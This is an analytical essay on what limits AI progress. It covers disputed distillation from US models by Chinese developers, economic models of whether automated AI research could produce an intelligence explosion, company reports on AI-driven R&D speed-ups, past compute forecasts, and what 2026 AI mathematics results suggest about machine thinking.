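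How much of this came from distillation is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also called distillation a legitimate and widely used method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Just Security concludes that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

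*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said this method, called distillation, appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and then reuse the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

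Nobody in that dispute has published a measurement that would resolve it, but the amounts of data involved make a large effect plausible. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distillation can't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, and it gets harder as the gap in size between the models grows. Ho therefore expects it to make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

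Ho is also sceptical that Chinese developers can make up the rest with better ideas, because the companies with the most compute can run more experiments, pay researchers more and read what their rivals publish. Developers in the two countries also borrow from each other. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models that anyone can download.

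Many customers care more about a model's price than about whether it is several months behind the best. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most corporate work doesn't need the best model, so China's chip shortage was no longer a reason for those customers to buy American models.

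## Automated AI research and forecasts of progress

Chinese developers have had plenty of good researchers and too few chips. If AI systems could do AI research, every developer would be in a similar position, because the number of researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips. These automated researchers could speed up progress sharply if ideas are the limiting input, but most of them would be waiting for chips if the limit is compute for experiments.

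Some observers take AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others call it "a mundane extension of existing software tools". *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes this disagreement in reporting on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

### Returns to research

Forecasts of how automating AI research would affect progress usually depend on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when the compute needed for a given level of performance halves.

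Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But researchers have already found the easiest improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. If the returns to research are above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty and each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If the returns are below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

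The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took a year and twice as many researchers got twice as much done.

| Returns | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Taken literally, the first row implies infinite efficiency after 41 months, so some other limit would have to stop the growth before then. The second row also counts as an explosion, but a slow one. A thousandfold gain would take a little over eight years, compared with ten if the returns were exactly 1.

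In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding ideas may grow faster than the machines improve.

Economists estimate the returns by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives returns of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates: 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and image recognition include 1, and the range for language models starts at 1.07. All of these figures depend on measurements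 of past software progress, which differ enormously for language models.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The simple model includes only researchers, but they have to test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips available for this is fixed too. How far researchers can replace experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

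If compute and research labor are substitutes, many automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research. If they are complements, the number of experiments limits research, however many researchers there are. Progress could still accelerate, but only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could start an intelligence explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

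They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured the second input as raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that neither input can replace the other.

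An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both answers.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Price of a unit of compute | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Units needed for one frontier-scale experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of one frontier-scale experiment | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Units of compute per researcher | 1 | 100 |
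| Frontier-scale experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

Compute became ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and the company bought a hundred times as much per researcher. That gives an elasticity of substitution of 2, so the company seems to have replaced people with compute very readily. But frontier models grew a hundredfold, so each full-sized experiment became ten times more expensive relative to researchers. The company still bought exactly one experiment per researcher, as if neither could replace the other, so the elasticity is 0 when compute is measured in full-sized experiments.

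Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data. But taking the size of frontier models into account completely changes the answer, which should not happen if raw compute is the right measure.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the compute used for training, at every company and in every year. They based this on a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That makes the ratio of experiment to training compute 27 times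 higher than Whitfill and Wu assumed. The first estimate is also uncertain, because calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements.

So the study does not show whether compute would hold automated researchers back, but it does show that the answer depends on how large experiments have to be. A team that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth the size of frontier models can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed reduction in experiment size only makes research faster. Experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to frontier models to remove the ceiling.

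### Scale-dependent innovations, for and against

Small experiments are least useful for finding scale-dependent innovations such as the Transformer, which seem to have mattered most.

If most past progress in algorithms came from innovations whose benefits grow with compute, much of it would not have happened with a fixed stock of chips, which is an argument against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought calculated the difference from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. Algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient as compute grew, but the gain would have been 155-fold if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute requirement would then have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Even this slower progress came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which researchers can make only once.

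Forethought also replies that if each level of compute makes a new set of innovations worthwhile, progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of what remains to be found at 10²⁷. Researchers have had years to search for methods that help small models, but very little time for those that help only the largest. An explosion that began after another large increase in compute might yield many such methods at once. On this view, scale dependence makes past rates a poor guide, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

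The reply is a good reason for uncertainty, but automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Suppose a developer's chips can complete one 10²⁷-FLOP run every three months. If the developer used them for nothing else, it could test four ideas a year at full size, or 4,000 at a thousandth of the size. A million automated researchers would have to choose which ideas to test in the four full-sized runs. They might choose much better than people do, and their better judgement would then replace some of the compute, though nobody has measured how much.

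### Dividing the work

Automated researchers might also duplicate each other's work. Doubling a bakery's staff, ovens and flour at least doubles the bread, because the new staff can do exactly what the existing staff do. In research, though, discovering the same algorithm a second time adds nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models neglect this difference.

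Those models do allow for some duplication. They might assume, for example, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. But they apply the same factor to every doubling. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so progress would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as fast. Trammell thinks there is a limit to how fast research can go at any given time, however many researchers there are. No number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes and see the results before making more.

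AI research also has steps like this. If an improvement takes twenty training runs, and each takes two weeks and depends on the last, it takes 40 weeks however many researchers work on it. Faster chips would shorten the runs, but more chips might not. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. Copies of one model may be bad at avoiding duplication because they tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

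Better simulators or better ways of organising teams of agents can raise the ceiling by letting more researchers work usefully at once. In Trammell's analysis, the effect on progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate.

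It is unclear which case applies to AI research. Automated researchers have some advantages over people, since they can share code and experiment logs immediately and do not need years of education. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase does not help indefinitely. He proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents spend a fixed time trying to make a small language model train faster. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents stopped helping, and researchers could then measure how much this limit rose with better coordination tools.

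### Tadepalli's simulations

AI is likely to automate research one task at a time. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models this process with two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

An explosion requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. Suppose AI did 90% of the tasks instantly, and doing more of one task could not make up for doing less of another. People would still have to do the remaining 10%, so research could go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly make up for each other, which raises that limit to about 370 times, but the assumption comes from models of the wider economy because nobody has estimated it for AI research. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have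 to be spread over all of them, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures capability with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in the tests, Tadepalli estimates that with each doubling, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that still required people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from growing compute, Tadepalli finds capability returns of 3.45, above the required 1.

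That estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour lowers the share of work taken over at each doubling from 60% to 30%, and lowers the returns to about 1.4.

Efficiency is the tighter constraint. Tadepalli averages four measurements of how fast efficiency has grown, giving half the weight to the first, and divides the average by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The last column of the table shows the same division for each measurement separately.

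| Measurement of efficiency | Growth per year | Weight | Returns it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open models at a fixed science score, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed loss | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Improvements to language models that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
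| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | | 1.07 |

The average is so close to 1 that the choice of weights determines the result. Leaving out the last row raises the average to about 1.26. If only scale-independent improvements would continue with fixed chips, then only the last row applies, and there is no explosion.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. In 95% of them, efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52, and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with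 the fastest.

The model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for training new models or for experiments. It therefore can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion, and this omission makes the 49% too high. The model also leaves out full automation and the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to investigate. Those omissions could make the figure too low.

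### What companies have reported

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test of whether self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, where one point corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15%. With returns of 1, each new point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They calculate from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising.

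Reports of productivity gains from AI are hard to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a gain of about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI may also help with only part of the work. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like this to produce spurts of progress that run out.

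Google DeepMind has come closest to reporting whether AI is speeding up AI progress, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the technology site Decrypt, the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

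Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published the following month, on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it for the company's faster release schedule of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but did not claim that the process runs by itself.

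Both statements could be true. A company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster. And if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large part of the research and only keeping progress from slowing. The October statement is better evidence about acceleration because it refers to a measured trend, but it covers one company, and the trend could have changed since.

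Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR studied the same question at Anthropic, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation anyway.

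### Two forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

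Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate of 0.83 for chess, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil thinks that what Patel expects probably won't happen that soon, but the two forecasts are closer than they look, because full automation could come years after AI outperforms every expert, and a 20% chance within about two years is high.

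The progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can come up with difficult ideas. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because mathematics needs little experimental compute. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little compute, much as the rules of Go determine who won. An idea for training a better language model may need a large, expensive run before anybody knows whether it works. Patel's forecast is most plausible if small experiments are usually enough, or if AI becomes very good at predicting the results of large ones. Published returns so close to 1 don't yet justify confidence in either date.

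### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

Forecasters have expected compute to run short before. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that progress along existing lines was quickly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. They estimated that reducing the error rate of a model's first guess on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion.

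Nobody tried to spend that much. CoCa reduced the error to 9% in 2022 with less than a quarter of the compute used for GPT-3, and researchers largely moved on to other tests, partly because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. As a result, nobody has properly tested the estimate for 5%. The broader warning came too early, since the largest training runs kept growing for at least six more years.

CSET's *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) made a more specific forecast. OpenAI had found that the compute used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, and the report concluded that this growth could last at most a few more years and might already be ending. The arithmetic is convincing. Doubling every 3.4 months is 11.5-fold growth a year. Even with chips giving 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would have cost about $1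 trillion by 2026.

GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, whereas the 3.4-month doubling trend would have required more than two million times as much over six years. CSET was right that the trend could not continue, although OpenAI's small sample had exaggerated it. But the increase was still enormous, and it was wrong to conclude from the forecast that compute would soon stop driving progress.

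Both forecasts underestimated how much companies would spend. A 3,000-fold increase in compute implies that spending on the largest run rose about 260-fold, after allowing for cheaper chips. A forecast that treats budgets as fixed leaves out the money that better models bring in. (Moravec made the opposite mistake when he expected cheap computing to arrive sooner than it did.) Both forecasts also predicted that progress would come to depend on more efficient methods. This has proved true to a considerable extent, through better data and reasoning training.

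If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost more than $500 billion in five years. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and economic growth as possible limits. If spending levelled off, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and developers would have to get most further progress from software.

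## What the cases say about how machines think

People who disagree about what held machine learning back often disagree about what thinking is. Those who blame slow computers tend to believe that limits on computing shape thought, in people as well as machines, while those who blame missing ideas tend to see thought as knowing where to look, as Simon did. If the main obstacle was a shortage of text, a language model may be more like a library that answers questions than like a mind.

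Mathematics provides a recent test of these views. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%.

### Three human limits

Simon explained people's choices by the limits on what they can know and compute. Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) extends this approach to intelligence as a whole. People have limited time, so they have to learn from few examples. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy what is in one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. A machine with different limits should therefore have a different kind of intelligence.

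People have to learn from few examples, since someone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to learn. A whole life provides less than a million hours of experience, while GPT-3's training text would take about 2,900 years to read aloud without a break. (Griffiths says more than 5,000, starting from a larger amount of text and counting each token as a word.) With so little data, people need a strong inductive bias (whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data), while a company training a model can often buy more data instead.

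Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to illustrate limited computation. Twenty moves are enough to solve it from any position, but the fastest people take about 50. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. Griffiths says the shortest solutions come from a gigantic lookup table, and concludes that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation, not a necessary part of intelligence.

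The Rubik's Cube example is weaker than it looks, because the cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, too many for a practical table. Herbert Kociemba's well-known solving program uses a subgoal. It first brings the cube into a restricted set of positions, then solves it from there using fewer kinds of turn. When a problem exceeds a computer's limits, programmers give it some of the same tricks that people use.

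Language models are a harder test of Griffiths's theory. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and distillation trains weaker models on the output of stronger ones, so machines have acquired some of the traits that Griffiths linked to human limits. A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it has to work through a long problem in steps, as Griffiths would expect. But it also learned from the writing of people who work in steps, so it may have copied the habit from them. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because it trained without human games. Go experts have called the play of such systems alien because they could not see what goal some moves served. That fits the theory, but it is only the players' impression.

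### The best program for a given machine

To say how limits should shape a mind, we need a definition of doing well within them. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), provide one. They object to theories that ask only whether a program would eventually reach the right answer. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the program that gets the best results on the machine it has:

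best program = the *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E)

Here *l* can be any program that machine M can run, and V is the average value of what the program achieves in the environments E. Lateness lowers V, so the definition accounts for thinking time.

Their main example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Suppose it has three methods of reading a postcode, with average payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds on the original machine, and the next letter arrives after 4 seconds. (The payoffs and times come from the paper, and the deadline is invented.)

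| Speed of the machine | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 s | 5 s | 7 s | A, payoff 0.2 |
| 1.4 times faster | 1.4 s | 3.6 s | 5 s | B, payoff 0.5 |
| Twice as fast | 1 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | C, payoff 0.7 |
| Ten times faster | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | C, payoff 0.7 |

Doubling the machine's speed changes which program is best. Going from two to ten times the original speed makes no difference, because the machine can already run its best method in time, and only a new method would improve the result. Progress is therefore limited by compute at the top of the table and by ideas at the bottom.

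Real letters arrive at irregular intervals. In simulations, Russell and Subramanian found that running a quick method first and slower ones afterwards beat the best single method by about 7% at the most productive sorting rate, with no extra computing. They suggest that an agent that may have to act at any moment should have several responses, from crude to sophisticated. Their reasoning from a mind's limits to its design is sound, and it applies to people as well as machines.

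They also speculated that good designs would remain good over a wide range of machine speeds. They relaxed their definition to include any program that could match every rival if run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. Alpha-beta pruning supports the speculation, since chess programmers used it for decades on very different computers. The LSTM is a counterexample, if we apply the idea loosely to training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows from about 6 times the Transformer's to 1,400 times as models get larger. No fixed factor would therefore be enough, and results on small machines can be a poor guide to which design works best on large ones.

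### Symbols as a way to save computation

In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Jun Sun (2026) makes a similar argument about symbolic AI, that symbols became central because computing was scarce. A driver at a junction can't track every car and pedestrian, so a traffic light reduces the scene to red, yellow or green, and the driver reasons from that. Self-driving cars that track everything could do without the light. Sun concludes that explicit reasoning makes up for what a simplified picture leaves out, and that richer models need less of such reasoning.

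The history suggests that limited compute was one reason researchers used symbols. The computer Moravec used in 1976 could barely hold one large photograph in memory, so a program had to reduce a scene to a few edges and labels. Researchers also lacked labelled examples, and Simon thought it more sensible to program knowledge into a machine than to make the machine learn it. Sun's essay contains no experiments that would separate these causes.

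The second part fits recent systems less well. Models have become far richer since 2020, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from training them to reason explicitly and at length. Sun could reply that a chain of ordinary sentences is not the symbolic reasoning Sun meant, but 42% of OpenAI's 372 results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sun does expect symbols to survive as a way for people to check what machines do, and Lean fits that prediction. Mathematics is still an awkward case for the theory, because an equation is not a simplified picture of a richer scene, so a model can't avoid the reasoning by observing more of the world.

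### Searching without trying everything

Simon believed that intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next. The clearest recent case is the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart. The conjecture was that such a map must also keep distant points apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

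In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

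A computer is highly unlikely to have found the example by trying maps until one worked, even though anyone can check it in minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map uses polynomials of degree seven, so its determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant. All of those terms have to cancel, but three such polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao gives 1,299, a small slip, and 120, which is the count for one polynomial, but the argument is the same.) Even someone who knew in advance that the map had 16 terms, with whole-number coefficients no larger than 12, would have more than 10⁴⁹ maps to try.

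Mathematicians later found a reason why the map works. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. Multiplying the factors together sends all three pairs to the same cubic. But a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor, and nearby pairs give different cubics. The conjecture ruled out this combination. Fitting it into three dimensions still took what Tao calls a miracle, but somebody who started from this idea would have had few maps to check. Claude Fable may have found the map another way, since this explanation came afterwards.

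Proofs are stronger evidence than counterexamples, because a program might find a counterexample by making many quick guesses, but a general proof has to cover every case. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that, among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. Eight weeks before OpenAI's release, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, rejected the idea that language models are good only at counterexamples. He also argued that if they were better than people at everything, their speed would have produced a flood of results.

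The small number of tokens used for each result also suggests a selective search. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes almost all of the 372 results to a single agent with a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens. If the model spent only 100 tokens on each idea, 20 million tokens would cover 200,000 ideas. The best chess programs of 1983 examined more positions than that before making a single move. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's estimate that all the tokens needed to find ten major results from August cost about $2,000.

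OpenAI found those ten with an internal version of Astra. The model's size is not public, but if it used 100 billion parameters for each token, 20 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 200 million times as many, so nearly all the computing went into learning where to look rather than into the search itself.

This is Simon's selective search, with the knowledge learned instead of programmed. He was right that fast guessing would not solve problems with very few acceptable answers, but wrong to expect that people would have to supply most of the judgement and that supercomputers would not be critical to progress. Nobody can read a language model's rules of thumb the way anyone could read the rules in his programs. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results,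 so the evidence that the search was selective comes mostly from arithmetic, not from observing the search.

OpenAI was much less selective about which problems to try. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and got results on 9% of them. A mathematician who needed a year for each attempt could never try that many.

### Models as a way of organising culture

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating large models as intelligent agents is a mistake, and compares them to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can use without knowing how it arose. Similarly, a language model condenses a vast amount of writing and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants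 wrote. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi connect this view to Simon, who saw institutions as a way for people with limited minds to manage a complicated world.

The gains from better training text support this view, and so do some of the mathematical results. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions used the trick on two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart". Farrell and colleagues had suggested that large models might reveal such connections across human knowledge.

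But recombining ideas also takes judgement, because there are too many combinations to test them all. A model that knew 1,000 techniques could pair them in about half a million ways, and twenty million tokens would allow only 40 per pair, far too few to test one. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", which seems fair even though the techniques were old, since human mathematicians also work largely with other people's techniques.

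That points to the main weakness of the argument, which is that where a system's knowledge came from doesn't settle what the system can do with it. People learn most of what they know from others, and they are still agents. Farrell and colleagues do give separate reasons, saying that large models simply sample text and have no conception of truth and falsity, that scaling won't change this, and that models are least accurate in rare or new situations.

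The claim about truth was more convincing when models learned only to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, a grader checks whether an answer is right, and training makes successful methods more likely. AlphaZero learned this way without any human games. Of the 372 results, three had been withdrawn and 14 repaired by October 10, which is a low error rate for work on open problems. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that such training goes beyond scaling, which they defined as adding data and computing power to current designs, so their forecast about scaling alone has not had a clean test.

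Models, like people, are probably less reliable on unfamiliar problems. But the results rule out the stronger claim that a model can only give back what its training text contained, because nobody had written down the solutions to these problems.

The evidence on goals still favours Farrell and colleagues, who regard forming new goals as part of being an agent. In these cases, people chose what to work on. OpenAI posed the 4,000 problems, and Mathew prompted the question about the Jacobian conjecture.

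### Problems that come with a score

Benjamin Recht's *The Irrational Decision* traces the limits of machine learning to the problems instead of the machines. Farrell, a friend of Recht's, describes the argument in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. Machine learning is unnecessary when somebody can write an exact method as a program, and past examples don't help when a situation is too unpredictable. The "sweet spot" for machine learning is between the two, on problems with enough regularity to predict but no neat solution, such as reading handwriting. Nobody can state the rule for what counts as a 7, but most sevens look alike.

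Recht thinks benchmarks make this range look wider than it is. A fair contest between people and machines needs clear outcomes, good data and an agreed score, and developers need the same things to train a machine for the task. Shared tests like those in speech recognition therefore favour tasks that machines can learn, and winning many of them is little evidence of how machines would do on tasks that nobody can score. Recht points out that we don't know how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistic. In politics, people disagree about what the score should measure.

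Mathematics suits this account because a computer can check a proof. The choice of problems helped too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many of these are short questions with definite answers. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so the successes no longer depend on his style of question.

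Mathematics also shows that the sweet spot for machine learning should be widened to include problems that have an exact method, if that method is too slow to be useful. Listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one would find any proof that exists, but it would take far too long.

The claim about measurement is harder to test. Nobody has a precise way to score a tactful reply, yet chatbots learned to write them from people's ratings. If such ratings count as measurements, then almost anything people can judge is measurable, and the limit is much less restrictive than it sounds. Being able to score a task also doesn't let us predict when a machine will succeed at it. Mathematicians could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at any time since 1859, but AI did not help produce one until November 2026.

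Still, checking a proof measures only part of what mathematicians want. Bessis (2026) begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In his post on the Jacobian example, Tao tried to supply some of that understanding after the answer was known. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, signed a declaration on AI companies' work in the field. In the text, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the signatories accept that models can solve major problems in many fields. *Le Monde* ran the French version under a headline about how deeply the companies' aims diverge from those of mathematicians.

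### From what was scarce to what thinking is

A shortage shows what builders needed, which may not be what makes the finished thing work. Weak engines delayed the aeroplane, but a glider flies without an engine. Similarly, a shortage of training compute held back learned chess programs, but a home computer of the 1990s could probably have run a trained one at a champion's level. The shortage therefore doesn't mean that playing chess well itself takes a huge amount of computation.

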